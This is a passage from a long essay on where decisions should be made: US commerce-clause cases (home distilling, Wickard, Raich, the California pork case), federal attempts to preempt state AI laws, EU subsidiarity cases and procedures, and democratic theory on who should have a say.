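On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Justice Department had wanted the Court to take that case, AP reported in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* (2026). In its petition, the government asks only whether the ban is a necessary and proper means of carrying out the taxing power. Ream had also asked the Court to overrule or narrow *Raich*. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues replied in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*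 (2026) that the government no longer relied on the commerce power, and asked the justices to hold Ream's petition until they had decided the Texas case. The Supreme Court's docket for *John Ream v. Department of the Treasury* (2026) lists his petition for the justices' conference on 16 October and shows no ruling on it.

The Court has since given the hobbyists until 13 January 2027 to file their main brief, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Justice v. Scott McNutt* (2026), which shows no date for argument. The justices may also comment on commerce, but even a complete victory for the hobbyists on the tax question would leave *Wickard* and *Raich* in force.

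### Limits that politicians set

Jackson recalled that Chief Justice John Marshall, who described the commerce power very broadly in 1824, had warned that effective restraints on it would have to come from politics rather than from judges. American history partly supports Marshall. Congress has never tried to regulate home cooking, although it could make a good argument for doing so under *Wickard*. In 1978 it let adults brew beer at home tax-free, up to 200 gallons a year for a household with two or more adults, but distilling whiskey at home remained a crime. Wheat farmers ended the compulsory quotas by voting against them in 1963, and Congress replaced them with a voluntary programme the next year.

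Patients like Monson have won less from Congress. In December 2014, nine years after she lost, Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Congress has renewed that rule many times, but the federal ban remains law, and the protection lapses if Congress leaves the rule out of a budget.

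## California's pork rule and state AI laws: local rules attacked for their effects elsewhere

In *Wickard* and *Raich*, Congress could control a local act because of its effects on the national market. Businesses also point to such effects when they ask courts to strike down a state law on a subject where Congress has not acted. If they win, the state's rule disappears and no higher body makes the decision instead.

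In November 2018, Californians approved Proposition 12 with about 63% of the vote. It bans the sale in the state of pork cuts from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their legs or turn around. On some farms a pregnant sow spends 16 weeks in a metal crate about her own size, goes to another barn to give birth, and then returns to a crate for the next pregnancy. The ban applies wherever the pigs lived, and California imports almost all its pork. Two farming groups sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled against them five to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

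### One pig, many customers

The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in states like Iowa and North Carolina. A processor cuts up each pig and sends the parts to different buyers, so the loin might go to Los Angeles and the rest to Chicago. They said tracking every cut would be so expensive that farmers would have to raise most of their pigs to California's standard, including pigs whose meat would mostly be eaten in other states. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that many farmers couldn't afford to stop selling in California, which has about 13% of the consumer market for pork.

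According to the producers' complaint, quoted in the justices' opinions on FindLaw, farmers would have to spend $290 million to $348 million to rebuild their sow housing and make up for lost productivity. Raising a pig would cost over $13 more, or 9.2%. No court tested these figures, because the case ended before trial. The producers admitted that 28% of the industry had already moved to some kind of group housing, though some of those farms would need further changes. Some smaller producers told the Court that they welcomed the law as a chance to compete with the big firms.

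Outsiders' share of the cost depends on whether farmers can keep pigs raised for California separate from the rest. If every farmer complied for every pig and passed on the cost evenly, Californians would pay about 13% of it and everyone else the rest. If farmers raised separate herds for California, Californians would pay most of the cost. Kavanaugh thought separation was nearly impossible in practice, but Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, listed it as one of the producers' options.

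### Why the Court refused a rule against outside effects

The producers wanted the Court to strike down almost any state law with the "practical effect of controlling" commerce outside the state, and all nine justices refused. Gorsuch wrote that in a connected national market, many state laws, "maybe most", have that effect. State income taxes lead some people and companies to move, and environmental laws influence where companies build factories. Chief Justice Marshall noticed in 1824 that states' quarantine and health laws considerably influenced trade elsewhere, but he still thought the states could pass them.

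Gorsuch accepted something close to the second premise of the interdependence argument and used it to reject the conclusion. If a state can't pass laws that affect other states, and nearly all laws do, then states can pass hardly any laws. This argument is strong for a judge, because under the Constitution, states have the power to govern, but it is weaker against someone who thinks states should have far less power and can therefore accept the result.

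If the producers had won, pork from crated pigs would have gone back on sale in California, against the wishes of most of those who had voted, and the country would still have had no national pork standard. Gorsuch gave the example of horsemeat, which many states ban from sale as food. If a large enough burden on outside sellers could defeat such a ban, any product legal in one state might have to be legal in all of them. The most permissive state would then decide for the others, which is also a spillover.

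Kavanaugh worried about the opposite danger. If California could do this, another state might ban goods made by workers who earned less than $20 an hour, or fruit picked by immigrants without legal status. States with large markets could then impose their moral views on other states. Gorsuch replied that if the size of California's market counted against its law, voters in small states would have more power over what their own shops sell than voters in large states. That's true, but upholding the law gives voters in large states more power over farms in other states. Gorsuch suggested that the producers ask Congress for a national rule, which they had already tried several times without success.

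### How a majority on each question lost the case

The producers also relied on a 1970 case about cantaloupes. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its fruit there, although the grower could have packed it more efficiently elsewhere. The Court struck down the order, saying that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

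Gorsuch thought no court could weigh pork farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to crates and worries about food poisoning. He repeated an earlier justice's joke that this was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought courts could generally weigh such unlike things, and Sotomayor noted that courts often do so in other areas of law.

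The justices also disagreed about whether the producers had described a burden serious enough for the Court to weigh it against the law's benefits. Gorsuch thought that some out-of-state firms might merely lose sales to others that treated their pigs differently. Roberts thought the harm was wider, because even farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to comply.

| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers describe a substantial burden? | Result they favoured |
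|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | California wins |
| Barrett | No | Yes | California wins |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | California wins |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | The case continues |

Six justices thought courts could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the burden here was substantial enough. The pork producers needed five justices to accept both points, and only four did. So the ruling protects local choice less securely than the result suggests. Justice Kavanaugh pointed out that a better-drafted complaint might succeed.

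Gorsuch preferred to leave weighing the costs and benefits to voters and their representatives. But California's voters, much like the upstream council, got the benefits they cared about while outsiders paid much of the cost. Congress is the only elected body that answers to both groups.

### What a state still may not do

The case left in place the rule that a state may not favour its own businesses at the expense of outsiders. Before the Constitution, Connecticut charged duties on goods from other states and Virginia taxed their ships. A later New York law tried to stop out-of-state dairy farmers from using their lower costs to undercut the state's minimum milk price, and the Court struck it down in 1935.

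Judges look at how a law works as well as its wording, since a protectionist law may look neutral. The cantaloupe order never mentioned outsiders, but it steered packing work to Arizona. Proposition 12 passes this test because farmers in California and Iowa have to follow the same rule. The producers conceded that the law didn't discriminate.

### The same argument about AI

State legislatures have introduced 1,539 AI bills this year and enacted 280, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). President Trump tried to stop many state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained of "50 different regulatory regimes" and said that some states were regulating beyond their borders. He also accused states of forcing ideological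 bias into AI models, and singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The administration attacked that law again in July 2026, after Colorado had already repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump turned to lawsuits and the threat of funding cuts. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, including by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The commerce secretary was to list the most burdensome laws, and states on the list could lose some of their federal broadband funding. Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or the states' own use of AI.

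Private companies have sued too. In July 2026 the AI company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to people's pictures. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and the company appealed the same day. The judge didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case summary by the website AI Challenge Watch.

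xAI based its case on free speech, so it doesn't test the claim that states are regulating beyond their borders. After *Ross*, that claim would be hard to win against a law that treated local and outside companies alike. It wouldn't be hopeless, because six justices still think courts can weigh burdens against benefits.

Congress could settle the matter by law, but several attempts have stalled. A proposal to limit state AI laws through the 2025 defence bill failed (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, calling such development an inherently "interstate phenomenon" (quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird). Under its plan, states would have kept their usual powers over fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

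In June two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

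In July the two sponsors introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a federal official, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected to the override in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By late November, Congress had passed none of these.

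### Trained once, sold everywhere

Supporters of a federal override have a better factual case than the pork producers had. A farmer can keep two herds, at some expense, but a developer can't sensibly train a second frontier model just for Minnesota. If one large state sets rules for training, people everywhere get a model made under those rules, though most of them had no vote on the rules. Fifty sets of paperwork would also hurt a start-up more than a giant company.

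State rules can also contradict one another. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. If one state made developers correct their models' answers for differences between racial groups and another forbade it, no single version of a model could comply with both. When rules differ only in strictness, one version can comply with them all by meeting the strictest, but then the strictest state's choice applies to everyone.

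Defenders of state laws reply that a state's residents may set terms for what companies sell them. Even the pork producers accepted that a state could ban goods made with child labour, wherever the children worked. Although a developer trains a model once, it can then give the model different instructions, filter its answers or turn off a feature depending on where the user is. xAI could probably block the banned images only in Minnesota, though some users would disguise their location.

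A state also affects outsiders when it has no rule. If everyone uses the same model, a state that lets a developer release a dangerous one puts people in every other state at risk. If the federal government overrode state rules without setting a standard of its own, that spillover would remain, and the developer would decide for everyone. The state legislators made a related point when they warned that a freeze would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly.

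The trained-once argument is therefore a good reason for national rules on training, but a poor reason to stop states from regulating how people use a finished model. The March proposal roughly followed this division. The December order went further, since the Colorado law it attacked was about discrimination in how people use AI. The argument also gives no reason to prefer a lenient national rule to a strict one. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" rule, but someone who feared dangerous models could use the same reasoning to ask for a very strict one.

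### Equal treatment as a limit

The ban on discrimination lets outsiders challenge a law for how it treats them, whether its effects on them are large or small. The village's Sunday closing law is allowed as long as it applies to every shop. If the village closed only shops owned by people from the next town, those owners would have a good complaint, even if the narrower law cost outsiders less than closing every shop. A court can usually tell whether a law discriminates without tracing its effects to a foreign cannery.

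Equal treatment also gives outsiders some political protection, because locals who bear the same burden will complain about it. That protection was weak in the pork case, because California has few pig farmers to complain, although its shoppers do pay more for bacon. Equal treatment would not help the town downstream in the river example at all. The upstream council dumps its sewage to save money and would do so whoever lived below, so the people who drink the water need a rule about harm.

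## The European Union's test for acting centrally

The town downstream needs a rule about harm, but that doesn't mean the highest available government should write it. The European Union's laws override those of its 27 member states, so the states agreed on conditions that the Union must meet before it legislates. The best known is *subsidiarity*, the principle that a higher body should act only where lower ones cannot achieve the aim well enough. John XXIII relied on the same principle to limit the world authority he proposed in 1963.

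### Four conditions

The conditions are in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, part of the treaty's *Title I Common Provisions*.

1. *Conferral*: the member states must have given the Union power over the subject.
2. *Shortfall*: the states must be unable to achieve the aim "sufficiently", whether through national, regional or local government.
3. *Comparison*: the Union must be able to achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".
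4. *Proportionality*: the Union may do no more than the aim requires.

Subsidiarity allows the Union to act only if member states can't achieve an aim sufficiently themselves and the Union could achieve it better. Except where the Union's power is exclusive, as it is over customs duties, this test applies to its legislation, including on shared subjects such as the environment, transport and consumer protection. According to the European Parliament's guide *The principle of subsidiarity*, states may legislate on these shared subjects only to the extent that the Union has not.

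Suppose the two towns on the river are in different member states. Under the externality criterion, the decision would move to the Union because the sewage crosses a border. Under Article 5, the spillover would not by itself justify Union action. If the two countries have already agreed to build the treatment plant, they are achieving the aim themselves and the Union has no reason to act. If the upstream country refuses, the Union may act only if it can achieve the aim better than they can. Even then, proportionality favours limiting the sewage that crosses the border over regulating every drain in both countries.

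The words "scale or effects" resemble the cost savings from central provision and the spillovers that Oates set aside in his theorem. But Oates compared only how well each arrangement would do, whereas the treaty also has a threshold. Suppose the aim is for 90% of Europe's bathing lakes to be clean. The states manage 92%, and the Union could manage 97%. The states keep the job because they do it well enough. Rost worried that a very capable agent could always find something to do better than the institutions below it, but on this test, doing better isn't a sufficient reason to take over.

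The centre also has to justify acting, so the village wouldn't have to prove that it should decide about its own Sundays. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity*, describes the principle as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local body. He contrasts it with the view that everyone affected by a decision should make it. Under the treaty's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (EUR-Lex, 2016), anyone who proposes a Union law has to explain why the Union would do better, with figures "wherever possible".

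### Ashtrays and parasols

In 1998 the Union banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco. Under the treaty at the time, it couldn't harmonize national laws to protect health, so it relied on its power to improve the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and money move freely between member states. Germany sued, and in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2000), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the Union's highest court annulled the ban.

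Germany argued that tobacco advertising hardly crossed borders, since fewer than 5% of magazines went to other member states and trade in posters and ashtrays was practically non-existent. The Council, where national ministers vote on Union laws, replied that cafés in several countries could use the same advertising material because it was often in English. Finland had a better example of a spillover. It had banned direct tobacco advertising in 1976, yet in one month of 1996 the sports programmes on its national television channels included four hours of such advertising.

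The judges asked what each part of the ban did for the market. Countries were tightening their laws, so one of them would probably start to block foreign magazines that carried tobacco advertisements. The Union could prevent that by banning tobacco advertisements in magazines in every member country. But banning them on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. The law also didn't guarantee that a magazine that obeyed it could be sold in every country, because countries could still impose stricter rules.

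The Union also argued that different national rules distorted competition. The Court accepted this for sponsorship, since sports events were moving to countries that allowed it. Advertising agencies in lenient countries had an advantage too, but the Court called the effects of this on competition "remote and indirect". It held that only appreciable distortions could justify a Union law. National laws often differ in ways that affect competition at least indirectly, so if the smallest distortion were enough, the Union's powers would be "practically unlimited". Rehnquist made much the same objection in *Lopez*, though the European judges applied it to ordinary commerce as well.

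Britain, which supported the ban, had objected that no criterion could separate appreciable distortions from the rest. The Court gave only examples, such as differences in production costs, which had earlier justified Union rules on industrial waste. The judges were still willing to draw a line, although without a criterion it is as vague as Dewey's.

The Court annulled the whole ban because it couldn't save the valid parts without rewriting the law. According to European Sources Online, the Court had never before annulled a directive for going beyond the power to harmonize national laws. In 2003 the Union passed a narrower ban that covered the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events, but left posters and cinemas to the member states. Germany challenged that ban too, and lost in 2006.

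Germany had also argued that the 1998 ban breached subsidiarity. The judges never reached that argument, because the ban had already failed on conferral.

### A phone call from Spain

They did reach it in *Vodafone*, a case about the price of using a mobile phone abroad. When a German on holiday in Spain phones home, a Spanish network carries the call and charges the German network a wholesale price. The German network then charges its customer a retail price. In 2007 the Union capped both prices, and four large operators challenged the caps.

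The average retail charge had been €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service, according to the Court's press release, *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010). National regulators couldn't do much about the wholesale part of that charge. Miguel Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court on the case, explained that the German regulator has no power over the Spanish network, while the Spanish regulator has no incentive to use its power because the people who pay live in Germany (Middleton, 2009, *Roaming caps can stick, says key European legal advisor*). This is the same problem as in the upstream council example, and it is a good reason for a central rule.

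The case for the Union capping retail prices was weaker, since German regulators can control what German companies charge German customers. Maduro thought national authorities could perhaps regulate retail prices themselves once the Union had capped wholesale prices, though he still advised upholding both caps. The Court upheld both in 2010. It pointed out that states were under pressure to cap retail prices and would probably do so in different ways, without capping wholesale charges. If Germany had capped the retail price at 50 cents a minute while the Spanish network charged 70 cents wholesale, the German network would have lost 20 cents on every minute.

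That danger would have disappeared once the Union capped wholesale charges. The Court also argued that cheaper wholesale calls might not lead to cheaper retail ones, because few people choose a phone company for its roaming prices. This is a sound reason to cap retail prices, but national regulators could have done that. On subsidiarity, the Court relied on the "interdependence" of the two prices and held that the Union could legitimately think a common approach necessary. This is a small version of the interdependence argument. The Union had a strong claim to control wholesale prices, and the Court let it control retail prices too because the two were connected.

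Solicitors Journal described the ruling as widening the Union's power, because a realistic prospect that national rules would diverge was now enough for it to act. The Court had already accepted likely future obstacles for magazines, so this was a change of degree. The judges also stressed that the caps were exceptional and temporary, but the Union has since extended them several times, banned most roaming surcharges in 2017 and set its roaming rules to run until 2032.

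### Yellow cards

A European Parliament working paper found in 2021 that the Court had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity, and the Parliament's guide, updated since September 2025, reports no exception. The judges ask whether the Union's lawmakers were entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement of reasons, that the Union would do better, rather than making the comparison themselves. Challenges based on conferral have been more successful in court.

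By the early 2000s, the principle of subsidiarity had had little effect on the content of European law, according to *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword*, so reformers turned to procedure. Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object to a proposed law on grounds of subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, or one per chamber if it has two chambers, so the 27 member states have 54 votes in total.

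If objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18, the *yellow card* requires whoever proposed the law to review it and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. For police cooperation and criminal justice, the threshold is a quarter. The *orange card* applies if a majority objects under the ordinary procedure and the Commission, the Union's executive, keeps its proposal. Either 55% of the Council's members or a majority of votes cast in the European Parliament can then reject the proposal for breaching subsidiarity.

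National parliaments have never shown an orange card, and they have shown three yellow ones.

| Date | Proposal | Objections | What the Commission did | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Rules on strikes that affect companies working across borders | 12 chambers, 19 votes of 54 | Withdrew it, but denied any breach | No law |
| October 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the Union's budget | 14 chambers, 18 votes of 56 | Kept it | 20 states went ahead without the others in 2017 |
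| May 2016 | Pay rules for workers sent temporarily to another member state | 14 chambers, 22 votes of 56 | Kept it, because such work is by definition transnational | Law passed in 2018 |

Parliaments can therefore make the Commission answer them, but they can't stop it on their own. Even when the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2012, it gave the lack of political support as its reason. Its answer in 2016 came close to the externality criterion. Sending workers abroad affects two countries, but that alone doesn't show that they can't deal with it themselves. The objectors were also thinking about more than which level of government should act. Most were in poorer member states, whose companies would lose some of their advantage from lower wages.

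There may have been only three cards in so many years because the Commission avoids proposals that would provoke one, or because eight weeks is too short to organize enough objections. Parliaments do send many other comments. In 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies made three formal subsidiarity objections and sent 48 other opinions, according to IPEX (2026), the parliaments' information exchange. The European Parliament has proposed extending the deadline to twelve weeks, which would require a treaty change. In November 2025 it passed another resolution on subsidiarity by 337 votes to 245 (*Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity*, European Parliament, 2025). The resolution called for more openness and closer cooperation with national parliaments (*Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity*, European Commission,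 2026).

A national parliament can also go to court after a law has passed. The French National Assembly was the first to do so, in August 2024, over a regulation on managing asylum and migration. French rules allow 60 of its 577 members to start such a case, so a minority that loses a vote in the Assembly can still ask the judges to apply the test. The European Parliament's guide reports no ruling.

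### Who frames the aim

Whether the states fall short depends on what they are supposed to achieve. The states in the earlier example keep the job if the aim is for 90% of lakes to be clean, but lose it if the aim is 95%. If the aim is one identical standard for every lake in Europe, they will almost certainly lose it, because no state can legislate for the others.

The Court reasoned this way in *United Kingdom v Council* (1996). Britain had challenged a directive whose rules included a 48-hour limit on the average working week. The Court held that once the Council had decided to improve workers' health and safety and to harmonize conditions across the Union, setting minimum standards for everyone "necessarily" required action by the Union. Because harmonizing was part of the aim, a comparison of national and Union action could only favor the Union.

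Davies (2006), in an article also called *Subsidiarity*, argued that the principle is the wrong tool because it takes the Union's goals as given and addresses only who should carry them out. The real conflict is often between the Union's goal and something else that a country values, such as its own way of organizing work. Deciding only who can better achieve the Union's goal leaves that value out. Follesdal likewise concludes that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are given. Davies preferred a fuller version of proportionality, a test of whether the benefit of a central rule justifies the loss of self-government.

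The best reply is that the centre's description of its aim can be challenged. The aim must fall within a power that the states have conferred, and judges can check whether a law really serves it. They did so in *Tobacco Advertising* and, on a smaller point, in the British case. The directive had said that the weekly day off should in principle include Sunday. The Court annulled that sentence because the Council hadn't explained why resting on Sunday was healthier than resting on any other day. The village could therefore still choose its day of rest, at least when the centre was relying on a power over health.

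A court could also require the Union to state its aim as a result that matters to people, and to treat uniformity only as a means. In *Vodafone* the aim would then be that travellers pay a price close to cost. The states plainly couldn't achieve that for wholesale charges, but they might have achieved it for retail prices once the Union had dealt with wholesale ones. The test could therefore have allowed the wholesale rules but not the retail ones. Where uniformity is itself the useful result, as with a shared emergency number, the Union should have to show that it is.

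This reply gives judges a workable question, though they have seldom pressed it. It is weaker where the conferred power is as broad as improving a market, and it sets no standard for how clean a lake must be. Somebody has to set that standard, and if the centre does, it can keep raising it until every local body fails. This danger would be greatest with an AI that judges its own powers.

*Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* suggests that subsidiarity works better between a state and bodies such as churches, unions and universities than between levels of government. Many of these bodies claim an authority over their members that didn't come from the state. If a church held poor services, that wouldn't give the state a reason to take them over, because the state has no business deciding what the services are for. Most villages get their legal powers from a state, so they can't make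 quite the same claim. But when villagers decide what their Sundays are for, they are choosing an aim, and even if a central body could achieve its own aim better, that wouldn't show that the villagers' aim should give way.

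## A vote for everyone a decision might affect

A community's aim deserves less protection if pursuing it changes the weather on other continents. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. Texas doesn't stop him because it is too libertarian, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. People in the countries with worse storms can't vote in the United States, so foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers.

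In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) ask who besides the billionaire should have had a say. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which here means everyone on Earth. Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code, that all must approve what touches all alike. The maxim originally applied to guardians who shared responsibility for a ward and all had to agree before the guardianship could end. These guardians already had authority over the matter, so the maxim wasn't yet a claim on behalf of everyone who felt the effects.

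The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include in a democracy, but he saw problems with it. People in a city might have equal stakes in its schools but different stakes in its planning rules, so the city might need a separate electorate for each subject. People who paid more tax might deserve more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl warned readers not to dismiss this as absurd, though he suspected that the principle had "unlocked Pandora's box", as a paper in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022) recalls.

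### Goodin's way out of the circle

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the consequence that troubled Dahl. His article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the problem that a democracy can't choose its first electorate by voting, because that vote would already need an electorate. Most countries let history and territory determine who votes. Goodin objected that if democratic theorists accept whatever electorate history supplies, they have no grounds to criticize white-ruled Rhodesia, which shut out most of its people. He thought shared territory mattered only because neighbours' interests are usually linked, so those interests should determine who votes.

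From there, the argument runs as follows.

1. The electorate for a decision should contain everyone whose interests the decision affects.
2. Whose interests it affects depends on what the electorate decides.
3. What the electorate decides depends on who is in it.
4. To escape this circle, the electorate must include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect.
5. The possible outcomes depend on the agenda, and somebody has to set that too. So the electorate must include everyone whom any outcome of any possible agenda would affect.
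6. Nearly everyone could gain or lose from something that might go on nearly any agenda.

The circle is easiest to see with two people. Suppose a council must put a rubbish tip beside either Anna's house or Ben's. If only Anna votes, she will put it beside Ben's, and the decision will affect only Ben, who had no vote. If only Ben votes, the reverse happens. The obvious remedy is to let both vote, since either might get the tip.

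Including everyone who might be affected by any option on the agenda widens the electorate much further. The council could spend the money for the tip on a clinic in another country instead, so the clinic's patients could gain from its decision. Goodin concluded that, ideally, almost everyone alive would vote on almost every decision made anywhere. Lagerspetz (2015) quotes and criticizes this conclusion in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*.

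Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, sees no harm in including too many people, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and so make no difference to the result. But random votes cancel only roughly. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, a lead of 1,000 votes for one side is ordinary. If 1,000 other people have a stake and all vote the same way, their side would still lose about 16% of the time. With eight billion coin-tossers, it would lose almost half the time. The problem would disappear if people with nothing at stake stayed at home. But Lagerspetz points out that real people also vote from prejudice and from nosy preferences about how others live.

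Goodin knew that a worldwide vote on everything was impossible, so he offered fallbacks. One was to limit what any electorate may decide, so that nobody votes on other people's private lives. Another was international law requiring countries to compensate the outsiders their decisions affect. In *Global democracy*, Goodin also points out that national democracies limited rulers' arbitrary power and made them answer to someone else before giving everyone a vote, and the world could start the same way. People not yet born can't vote under any reform. Parents can speak for their children but hardly for descendants ten generations away, so in 2011 Goodin argued for legal duties to future generations, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when a government breaks them.

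Goodin's later proposal looks less like a single world electorate. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that electorates once had good reason to follow territory, because people who live close together interact more often, more deeply, more predictably and over a wider range of matters. For example, Japan was so closed before American warships arrived in 1853 that its laws affected hardly anyone who lived elsewhere. But nearness was only a proxy for this kind of interaction, and globalization has made it a poor one. Goodin would add a higher tier of government for matters that cross borders, with one vote for everyone affected, and leave local matters to local bodies.

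This is far more modest than a worldwide vote on everything, and it seems to give up part of the 2007 argument. If the money for a rubbish tip could always go to a foreign clinic instead, no matter is purely local. Goodin can leave the tip to the council only by applying a threshold much like Dewey's, based on how frequent, deep and certain the tip's effects on outsiders are.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius avoids the circle without including everyone. He counts people as affected if the options differ in value for them. Suppose one policy would make group X better off by 10 and group Y worse off by 10, while the other would make X better off by 5 and leave Y unchanged. Whichever policy wins, the two differ by 5 for X and by 10 for Y. So we can tell before the vote that both groups belong in the electorate and that nobody else does.

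It also matters who chooses the options. If the upstream council considers only two places to dump its sewage, the choice between them may make no difference to the downstream town, even though the town badly wants a treatment plant. Outsiders therefore need some way to add an option to the agenda. But a right to propose options is much weaker than a right for everyone in the world to vote on every council's budget.

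### Four suitors

The patients at the foreign clinic would gain if the council gave them its money, but that alone hardly entitles them to a say in how the council spends it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian Robert Nozick (1974) thought that even people affected much more deeply could lack a right to a say. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all of their lives, and the lives of anyone else who hoped to marry one of them. Nobody would suggest that the five of them vote on whom she marries. Nozick also imagined people who borrow a bus for a year, arrange their lives around it and then claim a say in whether the owner gets it back. He thought a person with the right to decide may still have to consider the effects on others, but those others have no right to a say.

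Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle can accommodate the suitors. On his view, they can have influence without a vote, such as by sending flowers and poems, and the woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so important that she gets a veto. But her right doesn't seem to depend on having the most at stake. She might be nearly indifferent between two of the men, one of whom will be miserable for years if she refuses him, and the choice would still be hers. A defender of the principle can always give her interest enough weight to produce that answer. But then we are choosing the weight to fit our belief that she has the right to choose, so the principle adds little.

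Nozick's examples are less helpful with the village because they rely on our already agreeing about who owns the bus and who may choose the woman's husband. A village vote also binds people who voted against it, including shopkeepers who wanted to open on Sundays. The villagers' authority over one another therefore needs a different explanation from the woman's authority over her own life.

### People who have to obey

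One explanation is that the villagers have to obey the law. Under the *all-subjected principle*, everyone subject to a government's authority should have a say in its laws. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges used this reasoning to argue that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle gives the villagers a vote on Sunday closing, but it leaves out the owners of the foreign cannery and the householder beside the busy road, because the village can't give them orders.

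The principle matches national borders less closely than it first seems to. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks abroad. Arrhenius adds that, on a natural reading, everyone is already subject to South Africa's laws, since anyone who went there and broke one could face prosecution.

The philosopher Arash Abizadeh made a more powerful argument of this kind in 2008. A state uses force, or the threat of it, to keep foreigners out, so its border laws coerce foreigners as well as citizens. If a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, he argued, its citizens have no right to settle border policy alone. David Miller replied that keeping people out of one country leaves them free to do many other things and so needn't count as coercion. His reply is easier to accept for a tourist than for a refugee with nowhere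 else to go.

Even if Abizadeh is right, his argument supports giving foreigners a say about the border, but not about parks or shop hours. The South African example would support giving everyone a vote on every subject only if we treated laws that people might one day encounter as if those laws already governed their lives.

A more serious weakness is that the all-subjected principle leaves out people who are harmed without being given orders. The upstream council gives the downstream town no orders. A country's fishing quota may bind only its own boats, as Goodin noted in 2007, but it affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) that the all-affected principle has to supplement the all-subjected principle anyway, and that the all-subjected principle works best as one part of it.

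Lagerspetz gives another reason for equal votes inside a state. As an academic with little property, he can neither obey nor break many of Finland's laws, and some American decisions probably affect him more. But Finland's parliament acts in the name of all its citizens, so he thinks its decisions concern him in a way that American ones don't. This explains why citizens should have equal votes once they form a political community, but not which matters the community may decide by itself.

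### Votes in proportion to stakes

If being affected entitles people to vote, it seems odd to give someone whose home is at risk the same vote as someone who will barely be affected. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) propose that each person's share of the votes on a decision should match their share of everything at stake in it. They argue that this gives people more control over their own lives.

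To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose three flatmates vote on three proposals. Each proposal benefits a different flatmate by 10 and harms each of the other two by 2. With equal votes, every proposal loses by two to one, so nobody gains. With weighted votes, the flatmate who wants a proposal has 10/14 of the votes, or about 71%, so all three pass and each flatmate ends up 6 better off.

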